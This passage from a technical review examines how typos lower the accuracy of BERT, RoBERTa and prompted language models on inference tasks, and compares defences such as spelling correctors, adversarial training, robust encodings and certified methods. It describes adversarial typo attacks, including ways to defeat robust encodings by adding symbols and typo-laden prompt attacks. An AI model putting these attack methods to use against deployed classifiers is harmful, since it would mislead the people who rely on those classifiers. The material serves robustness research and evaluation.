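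They tested each version, along with a ready-made spelling checker called After the Deadline, by using it to correct text before BERT classified its sentiment. The second column shows how many words were still wrong after correction when most longer words had a typo. The third shows how many different outputs an attacker could get from 100 different misspellings of one word.

| Corrector | Words still wrong | Different outputs per 100 typos | BERT, clean | One chosen typo | Two chosen typos |
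|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Pass-through | 10.2% | 30.3 | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Background model | 6.9% | 14.7 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3 | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The background model recognized words best, but BERT was slightly more accurate under attack with the neutral word. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to what they call sensitivity, shown in the third column. A corrector that turns many typos into a few outputs gives the attacker fewer ways to fool BERT. With the neutral word, every typo the corrector can't recognize becomes "a".

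The correctors' scores are all multiples of 0.5, so they probably come from about 200 reviews, and the two-point gap between the neutral word and the background model could be chance. The comparison with pass-through is more convincing. Pass-through and the neutral word left almost the same share of words wrong, but BERT did 7 points better with the neutral word after one chosen typo and 9.5 points better after two.

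The neutral word can lower accuracy when a label depends on names. On paraphrase detection, which also compares two sentences, it lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it replaced some correctly spelled names. Pass-through did not reduce clean accuracy on that task. After two chosen typos, accuracy was 81.5% with pass-through, 82.5% with the neutral word and 31.0% for BERT alone. In the earlier example of boats sinking in the Pacific and the Atlantic, replacing both names with "a" would remove the contradiction.

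A corrector also works better if its training typos resemble real ones. In *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021), a corrector trained on typos modelled on human mistakes fully repaired 56.8% of misspelled search queries, while one trained on uniformly random typos fully repaired 43.7%. The better corrector also wrongly changed 3.9% of the queries that had no mistakes. At those rates, it would damage more queries than it repaired if fewer than about 6% of them contained a typo.

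### Fine-tuning on misspelled copies

Noisy fine-tuning adds misspelled copies of the training pairs and keeps their original labels, so the model learns to connect unfamiliar fragments with familiar words. In Eger and Benz's experiment, it recovered about four fifths of the accuracy RoBERTa lost to heavy keyboard typos and lowered accuracy on clean text by only 1.2 points.

Older models seem to benefit less. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) fine-tuned two pre-BERT inference models on a small number of examples from Naik and colleagues' spelling test. Their accuracy on clean text didn't fall, but their accuracy on misspelled text didn't improve significantly. The lack of improvement may be because such models treat most misspellings as the same unknown word, but that may not be the full explanation, since the study also included a version that reads characters.

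#### Why random typos don't prepare a model for an attack

Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on sentiment data in which half the examples contained one random typo. This didn't help against typos chosen by an attacker. One such typo lowered accuracy to 41.0%, slightly below the ordinary model's 45.8% under the same attack.

Adversarial training, which repeatedly added typos that had fooled the current version of the model until accuracy stopped improving, reached only 47.0% accuracy under attack. The models learned their training examples well but failed when the attacker misspelled other words, apparently because they had memorized particular misspellings instead of learning to handle misspelled words in general.

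Adversarial training worked better for Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who used their Charmer attack to create the training typos. It roughly doubled BERT's accuracy under a one-character attack, but it lowered accuracy on clean text by about 5 points and did not protect against synonym substitutions. They consider this approach more promising than typo correctors, although finding each typo can require running the model hundreds or thousands of times.

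Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, describe a cheaper way to find harmful typos. For each training example, their program works in three steps:

1. It calculates the gradient of the model's error.
2. It takes the single-character variants of the text and uses the gradient to estimate how much each would increase the error.
3. It trains the model on the variant with the highest estimate.

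Each batch also contains examples that the program alters by changing their vectors slightly, without a typo.

The method was tested on DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT, using a dataset where the model classifies how two words are related in meaning. This task is closer to inference than sentiment analysis is, but each input has only two words, so a typo does more damage.

| Random noise in the test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Changed vectors only | Changed vectors and harmful typos |
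|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 89.8% | 89.6% |
| Deleted letter | 60.7% | 60.8% | 65.1% |
| Swapped letters | 56.8% | 57.2% | 62.8% |
| Doubled letter | 68.5% | 68.7% | 72.5% |

Training on harmful typos raised accuracy on misspelled words by 4 to 6 points and barely lowered it on clean ones. Training with small changes to only the vectors made hardly any difference, because a typo that breaks a word into new tokens moves its vectors much further.

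Most of the loss remained, and the gain may not carry over to an ordinary RoBERTa, because Cohen and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, using 1,000 examples. In a separate test with word-level noise, the vectors-only version helped models trained this way a lot but improved a fully fine-tuned model by only 0.9 points on average.

### Giving similarly spelled words the same code

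Robust encodings give the same code to words that are easily confused through typos, without trying to work out which word the writer meant. Jones and colleagues group 100,000 common English words this way and use the most frequent word in each group as its code. They replace each word in a text with its code before passing the text to BERT, which they fine-tune on the encoded text in the normal way. If every permitted misspelling of a word has the same code, an attacker can't change BERT's input by misspelling that word.

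The permitted typos are the ones described earlier: one insertion, deletion, replacement or swap per word, with the first and last letters fixed.

#### Working through "at", "about" and "abet"

Two words are linked if one typo could produce the same string from both.

- "At" and "abet" are linked by "aet", which is "at" with an added *e* or "abet" without its *b*.
- "Abet" and "about" are linked by "abot", which is "abet" with *o* in place of *e* or "about" without its *u*.
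- "At" and "about" are not linked. One typo can stretch "at" to three letters at most and shorten "about" to four at least.

The simplest scheme puts all directly or indirectly linked words in one group. All three words then become "at", and no permitted typo can change that. But BERT can no longer distinguish "at" from "about", even in text without typos. "Man" and "men" also get the same code, which is a problem when an inference label depends on whether there is one man or several.

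Jones and colleagues' second scheme allows a little instability in exchange for keeping more words apart. It looks for groups with a low value of

cost = 0.7 × *N* + 0.3 × *D*

*N* is the average number of codes that a word's permitted spellings can lead to. *D* measures how much meaning is lost by giving different words the same code. It is zero when every word has its own code, and rises most when two frequent words share one. Both are averages that give frequent words more weight.

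Each word has a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. A group's vector is the average of its members' vectors, weighted by frequency. *D* is the average squared distance from each word's vector to its group's vector.

As an invented example, suppose "at" makes up 70% of the occurrences of these three words, "about" 29% and "abet" 1%. A typo that could come from two words gets the code of the more frequent one, so "aet" gets the code of "at" and "abot" gets the code of "about".

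| Groups | *N* | *D* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| at + about + abet | 1.00 | 0.426 | 0.828 |
| at / about + abet | 1.01 | 0.019 | 0.713 |
| at / about / abet | 1.02 | 0 | 0.714 |

The second grouping does the least harm. "At" and "about" keep separate codes, and no typo can change either code. "Abet" is encoded as "about" when spelled correctly but as "at" when typed as "aet", so an attacker can still change its code. A sentence such as "Friends abet the thief" also loses its verb, even without a typo. These problems have little effect overall because "abet" is rare.

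For the full vocabulary, the program starts with every word in its own group. It repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger improves the score most, and stops when no merger helps. If a string isn't a permitted typo of any word in the vocabulary, the program replaces it with BERT's mask token.

### How the remedies compare on inference data

Jones and colleagues tested all three remedies with BERT and allowed the attacker one typo in every word of the premise and hypothesis. Their noisy training added four randomly misspelled copies of each example. Their spelling corrector was the version of Pruthi and colleagues' design that substitutes the neutral word "a" for any word it can't identify.

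"Guaranteed" accuracy in this table means exact robust accuracy.

| Task | System | Clean | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | BERT | 84.6% | 0.7% | – |
| MultiNLI | Noisy training | 83.0% | 15.4% | – |
| MultiNLI | Corrector | 75.9% | 23.0% | – |
| MultiNLI | Encodings, all linked words together | 65.7% | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| MultiNLI | Encodings, balanced groups | 69.1% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
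| RTE | BERT | 71.1% | 1.8% | – |
| RTE | Noisy training | 63.5% | 1.4% | – |
| RTE | Corrector | 54.9% | 21.3% | – |
| RTE | Encodings, all linked words together | 52.7% | 47.3% | 46.6% |
| RTE | Encodings, balanced groups | 59.2% | 52.7% | 49.8% |
| QNLI | BERT | 88.6% | 0.7% | – |
| QNLI | Noisy training | 87.4% | 10.7% | – |
| QNLI | Corrector | 80.5% | 32.3% | – |
| QNLI | Encodings, all linked words together | 73.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% |
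| QNLI | Encodings, balanced groups | 76.6% | 74.5% | 71.9% |

With balanced groups, BERT labelled 65.3% of the MultiNLI pairs correctly under attack, compared with 23.0% for the corrector. The real gap is probably larger, because the attack on the systems without encodings tried only a handful of typos per word, and a more thorough search would lower their scores further.

Balanced encodings lower accuracy on clean MultiNLI text by 15.5 points, compared with an average of 10.1 across the six tasks in the study. Accidental typos usually lower an undefended model's accuracy by less than that. In the tests described earlier, even 20 typos per 100 words lowered BERT's accuracy by about 11 points.

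BERT performs poorly on RTE with the encodings. The balanced version scores 59.2% on clean text, and its guaranteed accuracy of 49.8% is no better than random guessing. RTE has far less training data than MultiNLI, which may make it harder for BERT to learn to use the codes.

The corrector also lowers accuracy on clean text much more for inference than for sentiment. BERT lost 8.7 points on MultiNLI and 16.2 on RTE, compared with 4.2 on film reviews in the same study. A likely reason is that the corrector replaces rare words with "a", which does more harm when one word can decide the label.

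#### Why the guarantee is exact

A ten-word sentence has too many permitted misspellings to test them all. But BERT receives only the codes, and the permitted misspellings of most words map to one or a few codes. Each word's code depends on that word alone, so the number of possible encoded sentences is the product of the number of possible codes for each word. If seven of the ten words have one possible code, two have two and one has three, there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 encoded sentences to check.

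Jones and colleagues run BERT on every version of a pair. If all the answers are correct, no permitted typo can make the model fail on that pair. If any answer is wrong, an attack exists, because some permitted misspelling produces that version. The resulting accuracy is therefore exact, except for the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 versions, which the researchers count as failures.

With balanced groups, 35.4% of MultiNLI pairs and 25.2% of RTE pairs have only one possible encoding, so typos can't affect them at all.

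The same calculation isn't practical for a corrector that uses context. A typo in one word can change how the corrector handles the words around it, so the researchers would have to test every combination of typos in the sentence.

Encodings lose less accuracy on clean text when they cover a simpler kind of typo. In a separate test, the attacker could reorder the inner letters of every word but not add or remove any. This reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.3% to 4.9%. With encodings based on the first letter, the last letter and the sorted inner letters, accuracy was 75.9% with or without the attack, which is 8.4 points below ordinary BERT on clean text.

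### What happens when the attacker breaks the rules

The guarantee applies only to the permitted typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested balanced encodings on sentiment data with the five restrictions described earlier, then lifted the restrictions one at a time. The last column is calculated from the attack success rate and a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

| Restriction lifted | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
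|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96% | 83.1% |
| Words need at least four letters | 0.96% | 83.1% |
| One edit per word | 5.46% | 79.4% |
| Last letter stays fixed | 71.72% | 23.7% |
| First letter stays fixed | 88.93% | 9.3% |
| Lowercase letters only | 98.09% | 1.6% |
| All five | 100% | 0% |

Lifting the length rule made no difference because the encodings already cover short words. Lifting the lowercase rule, which also lets the attacker use digits, symbols and spaces, removed almost all the protection, probably because a string like "for$ce" isn't a permitted typo of any word and the program therefore replaces it with a mask marker. The attacker can then delete any word from BERT's input by adding one symbol to that word.

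Pruthi and colleagues' corrector failed in much the same way in the test described earlier, although it was weaker to begin with.

The defenders chose these limits to keep the text readable for people, citing the research on jumbled letters mentioned earlier. Readability is a reasonable argument for leaving the first and last letters unchanged, but a weak one for the lowercase rule, since most people can easily read "for$ce". An attacker also has no reason to follow either rule.

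Converting text to lowercase and removing digits and symbols from inside words might close the largest gap with little effort. "For$ce" would become "force" again, and "fo$ce" would become "foce", which the encodings already cover. But this would not handle added spaces or changes to first and last letters. Covering those would link many more words, such as "cat", "hat" and "at", and so further lower accuracy on clean text.

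### Certified methods for edit distance

Two recent approaches can certify a model's answer against insertions, deletions and replacements anywhere in a text, including at the start and end of words. Neither is yet a practical defence for RoBERTa or T5 on natural language inference.

#### Limiting the effect of each edit

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, introduce LipsLev, which limits how much one character edit can change a classifier's scores. The number of edits that it can certify is

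certified edits = (score of the predicted label − score of its closest rival) ÷ largest possible change in that gap per edit

rounded down. If the gap is 2.4 and one edit can change it by at most 1, no combination of two edits can change the answer. LipsLev keeps the largest change at or below 1 by scaling the output of each layer during training. It then needs to run the model only once per text, without searching through any typos.

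On film reviews, one LipsLev model had a clean accuracy of 69.7%, and the method certified its correct answers against any one edit for 18.7% of the reviews and any two edits for 1.8%. When the researchers tested every possible single edit, the model withstood all of them on 45.2% of the reviews. The method therefore failed to certify more than half of the reviews on which the model withstood every single edit. Without the scaling, similar models reached 86% to 89% clean accuracy, but the method could certify none of their answers.

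LipsLev works only for convolutional classifiers, a simple type of network, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also describes it this way. Extending it to RoBERTa or T5 would require a limit on how much one edit can change the tokenizer's output. The models would also have to change, since there is no general limit on how much a small change in input can alter the output of their layers.

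Short texts are also harder to certify. The film reviews that LipsLev certified averaged 127 characters, compared with 98 for those it did not certify. Inference hypotheses are often shorter than 98 characters.

#### Deleting most of the words and taking a vote

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) certifies RoBERTa itself. It makes thousands of copies of a text, deletes most of the words from each copy at random, uses RoBERTa to label what remains, and returns the most common label.

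The method works because the random deletions often remove the attacker's changes. If the program deletes each word with probability 0.8 and the attacker has replaced two words, both replacements are missing from 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the copies. The attack can't affect those votes. With a deletion probability *p*, the vote is safe from *r* word edits if

lead of the winning label over the runner-up ≥ 2 × (1 − *p*^*r*)

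The lead is the difference in vote share. With *p* = 0.8, two edits require a lead of 0.72 and three require 0.98, so a lead of 0.9 is enough for two edits but not three. The program estimates vote shares from a sample, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

CERT-ED counts edits in whole words, so a misspelled word is one edit no matter how many typos it contains or where they are. A capital letter or dollar sign gives the attacker no extra advantage. Splitting a word with a space counts as two edits.

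Accuracy drops only modestly on long texts. On news articles averaging 38 words, it fell from 94.8% to 93.3%, and the certificate typically covered two word edits. On a dataset of real and satirical news averaging 385 words, it fell from 94.2% to 92.1%, and the certificate typically covered eight edits. The largest drop was on film reviews, from 93.5% to 88.3%, perhaps because a single word such as "not" matters more there.

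Inference would be much harder. By the formula above, even a single-word edit requires the program to delete at least half the words. At the 80% rate used for short news articles, an eight-word hypothesis would keep fewer than two words on average.

A more basic problem is that a small edit can change the correct label. If the premise says that the museum is open, "The museum is open" and "The museum is closed" need different labels, although they differ by only one word. A certificate covering one-word edits would guarantee the same answer for both, so one answer would be wrong. LipsLev has the same problem with "now" and "not", which differ by one character. For inference, a useful certificate would have to exclude edits that change the label, and edit distance alone can't identify them.

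In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text, because longer texts can lose more words without becoming unclear. They report that the typical certificate covers up to 10^30 times as many altered texts as earlier methods, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. That factor is probably only about four or five extra word edits, since each extra edit in CERT-ED's results multiplied the number of possible texts by roughly a million or more. A lower deletion rate should suit short hypotheses better, but it doesn't solve the problem of "open" and "closed".

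### Choosing a remedy

Whether noisy fine-tuning is worthwhile for accidental typos depends on how common and severe they are. Suppose it lowers accuracy on clean pairs by 1.2 points and removes about four fifths of the loss on misspelled ones, as in Eger and Benz's test. RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI pairs with one typo would rise from 85.3% to about 88%, but overall accuracy would improve only if more than about a third of the pairs had a typo. With typos as severe as Eger and Benz's, overall accuracy would improve if just 3% or 4% of the pairs were affected.

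The training data should include typos similar to those expected in use and keep the clean examples. If the texts are very noisy, a spelling corrector may also help, preferably one that leaves unknown words unchanged. A byte-level model such as ByT5 is another option if its lower speed is acceptable. Robust encodings are a poor choice for accidental typos because they usually reduce accuracy more than the typos do.

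None of these remedies is enough on its own against a deliberate attacker. Encodings offer the strongest protection on MultiNLI if something else, such as a form that rejects unusual characters and unknown words, can enforce the spelling rules. Otherwise, adversarial training is probably the better starting point, combined with limiting how often users can query the model and hiding its scores from them. Any such defence should be tested against attacks that ignore the spelling rules before anyone relies on it, since lifting a single rule cut the encodings' accuracy from 83% to under 2%.

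## Whether larger language models still lose accuracy to typos

Larger language models still lose accuracy to typos, though usually fewer points than RoBERTa. Replacing a fine-tuned RoBERTa or T5 with a prompted model therefore won't eliminate the loss. A prompted model answers from a written instruction, often with a few solved examples, without further training on the task. The new model is worth having if it is more accurate on the misspelled pairs, which a small drop from typos doesn't guarantee.

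### The same typos at nine model sizes

The clearest evidence on size comes from models that were all fine-tuned. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, trained nine models on XNLI in six languages and tested them on the same misspelled pairs. They took the misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and replaced up to four words per pair, about 14% of the English words. These are some of the English results:

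| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | With misspellings | Drop in points | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 279 million | 84.8% | 75.2% | 9.6 | 63% |
| mT5 | 580 million | 84.5% | 74.3% | 10.2 | 66% |
| mT5 | 1 billion | 88.8% | 80.4% | 8.4 | 75% |
| mT5 | 3 billion | 90.1% | 83.1% | 7.0 | 71% |
| Falcon | 7 billion | 90.7% | 84.6% | 6.1 | 65% |
| mT5 | 13 billion | 91.3% | 86.0% | 5.3 | 60% |

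The largest mT5 was more accurate on misspelled text than XLM-R, the multilingual RoBERTa, was on clean text. But misspellings multiplied both models' errors by about the same factor (last column, calculated from the accuracies). The larger model lost fewer points mainly because it made fewer errors on clean text.

These drops probably overstate how much accuracy each model loses to typos. The misspelling list includes any two words one edit apart where an editor had replaced one with the other, so some entries are real changes of wording, such as the German "hören" (to hear) becoming "hörten" (heard). The comparison between models is still useful because they were all tested on the same altered sentence pairs.

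### Prompted models on natural language inference

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 prompted models on XNLI with MULTYPO, the typo program described earlier. The models were three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, from 1 to 13 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning (extra training to follow written requests). The typo rates were 10, 40 and 70 per 100 words.

MULTYPO's typos are fairly mild. The program never changes a word's first letter, and it picks neighbouring keys only from the same row. About 15% of its edits are insertions, and the rest are split equally between replacements, deletions and swaps.

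Each prompt included three solved examples and an instruction to answer with a label number. The typos went into the sentence pairs, including those in the examples, but not into the instruction or the example answers. The test covered 1,000 pairs in each of seven languages.

Typos reduced accuracy less on inference than on most of the other tasks. The Qwen models' average accuracy on XNLI hardly changed at 10 typos per 100 words, and the OLMo models lost less than 10 points even at 70. The Qwen models' accuracy fell from over 50% to around 45% on a reading comprehension test at the lowest typo rate, and from about 40% to 27% on mathematics problems at the highest.

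RoBERTa lost 5.8 points on MultiNLI when the same program made 10 typos per 100 words, so Qwen looks more robust. However, Zhao and colleagues plot the XNLI scores as averages over models and languages. Those averages may include scores close to guessing, because OLMo learned mostly from English and some of the models are very small. As with the image-reading models, typos can't lower such scores much.

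Dropping MULTYPO's keyboard rules, which hurt one Qwen model in mathematics and reading comprehension, made no significant difference to it on XNLI.

#### Size, instruction tuning and language

Within a model family, larger models lost a smaller share of their score. At 10 typos per 100 words, the relative drop across all tasks was 9.9% for the smallest Gemma, 5.7% for the middle one and 3.7% for the largest.

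Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but didn't make the models more robust to typos. On mathematics, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48% to 33% at 40 typos per 100 words. Adding more solved examples to the prompt didn't shrink the drop either.

The effect of language is less clear. The table gives each family's average score on clean text and on text with 10 typos per 100 words. The averages combine inference with other tasks, including translation, except in Bengali, where they include no inference tasks.

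| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4 → 57.5 | 62.3 → 58.8 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| German | 53.0 → 52.2 | 52.9 → 50.8 | 40.9 → 38.3 |
| Russian | 57.3 → 50.5 | 55.0 → 52.4 | 41.9 → 35.3 |
| Hindi | 45.6 → 41.3 | 41.0 → 36.9 | 26.9 → 24.6 |
| Bengali | 47.3 → 42.3 | 38.3 → 31.6 | 20.3 → 19.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models handle typos best in English. The results for Gemma and OLMo fit this, but Qwen lost a larger share of its score in English than in German or Russian.

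Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found the opposite pattern on XNLI. XLM-R lost 9.6 points in English, 5.4 in Turkish and 3.5 in Hindi. They attribute this to the number and kind of English words their program altered. The number can't be the whole reason, because the program altered a slightly larger share of Turkish words (15%) than of English words (14%). The ranking of languages seems to depend heavily on how the typos are made.

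### Frontier models in 2026

Three studies from 2026 tested commercial frontier models, though on other tasks and with versions that are no longer the newest. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, also used MULTYPO. This table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge:

| Typos per 100 words | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
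|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7% | 83.6% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 68.6% | 58.7% |
| 40 | 83.9% | 80.4% | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| 70 | 80.8% | 77.3% | 62.6% | 50.1% |

GPT-5.2 lost less than a point of accuracy at the lowest typo rate and about five points at the highest. Llama's first drop of 10.5 points doesn't fit the rest of the table, and its clean score is identical to Qwen's, so the clean score may be an error.

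Rewriting the questions in the style of a second-language learner lowered accuracy more than typos did. GPT-5.2 lost between 12 and 17 points, even though the rewritten questions contained no typos.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, report much larger losses. They changed one letter in 10% of the words and averaged accuracy over four tests: yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), two tests of common sense, and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K).

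| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos when it reasoned at length before answering. With keyboard errors it lost 14.7 points, about as many as Llama 3.1, a far weaker model.

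BoolQ is the closest of the four tests to inference, since the model must judge whether a passage supports an answer. The models with 7 to 9 billion parameters lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy on it. At 70 billion parameters, BoolQ accuracy was stable, but mathematics accuracy still fell by 13 points when letters were swapped.

The mathematics results need some caution because many of the failures involved damaged numbers, and a typo in a number can change the correct answer. MULTYPO doesn't alter numbers. This difference can't fully explain the gap between the two studies, because they also disagree on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best continuation of a text. Liu, Yang and colleagues found drops of about 3 points on HellaSwag, while Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found drops of 7 to 22 points in their four smaller models.

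Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' figures also vary a lot between experiments. In their main results, keyboard errors lowered Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K by 18 points and swaps by 28. In a second experiment with the same model, test and typo rate, keyboard errors lowered it by 5 points and swaps by 1. The results are therefore better evidence that typos lower frontier models' accuracy than of the size of the drop.

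#### The October 2026 study of input variations

In *Brittlebench* (2026, latest version October 2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues changed test questions in many ways that should leave the answer the same. The word-level changes included typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. For each model, the researchers took the most harmful word-level change on each of six multiple-choice tests and averaged the drops in accuracy.

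| Model | Average worst drop, in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 |

These figures are worst cases over several kinds of change, so they overstate the effect of ordinary typos. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on MMLU by only about 2%. Romanou and colleagues mention an even larger loss of up to 21% in their summary, but it seems to come from adding spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

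Size helped a little within the Qwen and Llama families, but GPT-5 did no better than a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. *LANTERN* (2026) also reports no clear link between size and robustness to typos across different models. Size seems to help mainly among models that share a design and training method.

Romanou and colleagues also found that a single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. Someone choosing between two models with similar clean scores should therefore compare them on misspelled text too.

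Larger models are still vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Charmer, the typo attack described earlier, had a success rate of 97.1% against Llama 2 on RTE.

### Typos in the instruction

A prompted model can also lose accuracy to typos in its instruction, which a fine-tuned RoBERTa doesn't need. Those typos can affect every pair the instruction is used with.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether typos still lower larger models' accuracy in *PromptRobust* (2023), originally called PromptBench. They left the sentence pairs clean and altered the instruction, searching for versions that lowered accuracy over the whole dataset. Two of their seven attack methods, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, used typos. The others replaced words, added irrelevant text or rephrased the instruction.

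The "T5-large" in the results is Flan-T5-large, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions on many tasks. UL2 is a larger related model with 20 billion parameters. The drops are relative, and the last two columns are averages over the study's 13 datasets, or nine of them for Llama 2.

| Model | Clean accuracy, MultiNLI | Drop on MultiNLI, all seven attacks | Average drop from TextBugger | Average drop from DeepWordBug |
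|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 81.4% | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| UL2 | 83.5% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| ChatGPT | 76.7% | 13% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | −3% (a gain) | 3% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.3% | 32% | 67% | 41% |

Flan-T5-large has only 0.8 billion parameters but was much more robust than Llama 2. Its training on labelled examples of many tasks probably matters more here than its size. *PromptBench* (2023), a paper on the software library that now has the original name, ranks ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the most robust. But in all three columns of drops above, ChatGPT lost more than UL2, and it lost less than Flan-T5-large only under DeepWordBug.

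Zhu, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 an easier test than the other models. Attacking it directly was too expensive, so they reused instructions that had made ChatGPT give wrong answers. The attacks could also make many edits. In one instruction that their human readers accepted, the model was told to act as a "grammar evaluation Lool" and "deciRe" whether a sentence was correct.

They also combined damaged instructions with AdvGLUE, the earlier set of sentence pairs that mixes typos with other attacks:

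| GPT-4 on MultiNLI | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean instruction, clean pairs | 81.1% |
| Clean instruction, AdvGLUE pairs | 63.6% |
| DeepWordBug instruction, AdvGLUE pairs | 59.5% |
| TextBugger instruction, AdvGLUE pairs | 47.9% |

Accuracy fell by 17 points on the altered pairs and by another 4 to 16 when the instruction also had typos. The last three scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 121, so each has a margin of error of almost 9 points, and the 4-point drop could easily be due to chance.

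These models are several generations old, but newer ones still do worse when instructions contain typos. Liu, Yang and colleagues added typos to IFEval, which checks whether a model follows specific requests about its answer. At 70 typos per 100 words, GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.4% to 52.9% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 74.7% to 55.5%. GPT-5.2 lost five times as many points as it did on MMLU at the same typo rate. Instructions often contain details that the model can't recover from context, such as a word it has to include.

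A company that labels sentence pairs can fix typos in its instruction more easily than typos in the pairs. It writes the instruction once and can proofread it, while other people keep introducing typos in the pairs.

### Fair comparisons with RoBERTa

The fairest comparison above is between XLM-R and the larger fine-tuned models, because all of them used the same training pairs, test pairs and misspellings. It supports replacing a small fine-tuned model with a larger fine-tuned one, but it doesn't show how well a prompted model would do.

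Comparing RoBERTa's 5.8-point loss with Zhao and colleagues' XNLI results is less fair because, although the typo program and the task are the same, the prompted models' averages cover seven languages and start from different clean accuracies. Comparing RoBERTa's loss on MultiNLI with GPT-5.2's loss on MMLU is not fair. MMLU's questions have four options and often contain several clues, so results on them don't show how GPT-5.2 would handle an eight-word hypothesis.

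A model that loses less accuracy to typos can still be less accurate on misspelled text, so accuracy on that text matters more than the drop. RoBERTa scored 85.3% on MultiNLI with a typo in every hypothesis, higher than GPT-4's 81.1% on clean pairs. The two tests used different samples, however, and newer models may well do better than GPT-4.

Prompted models may also have been trained on the test pairs, since MultiNLI and XNLI have been public for years, with labels, and could be in the models' web training text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that memorized examples might help a model answer correctly even when the prompt is damaged. But memorization could instead raise accuracy only on clean pairs, which would make the drop look bigger.

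Someone deciding whether to switch from RoBERTa to a larger model can best test the two by collecting a few thousand new pairs from their own users, labeling them, and running both models on the original text and on a corrected copy. RoBERTa should be fine-tuned on text with typos first, since that costs less than replacing it.
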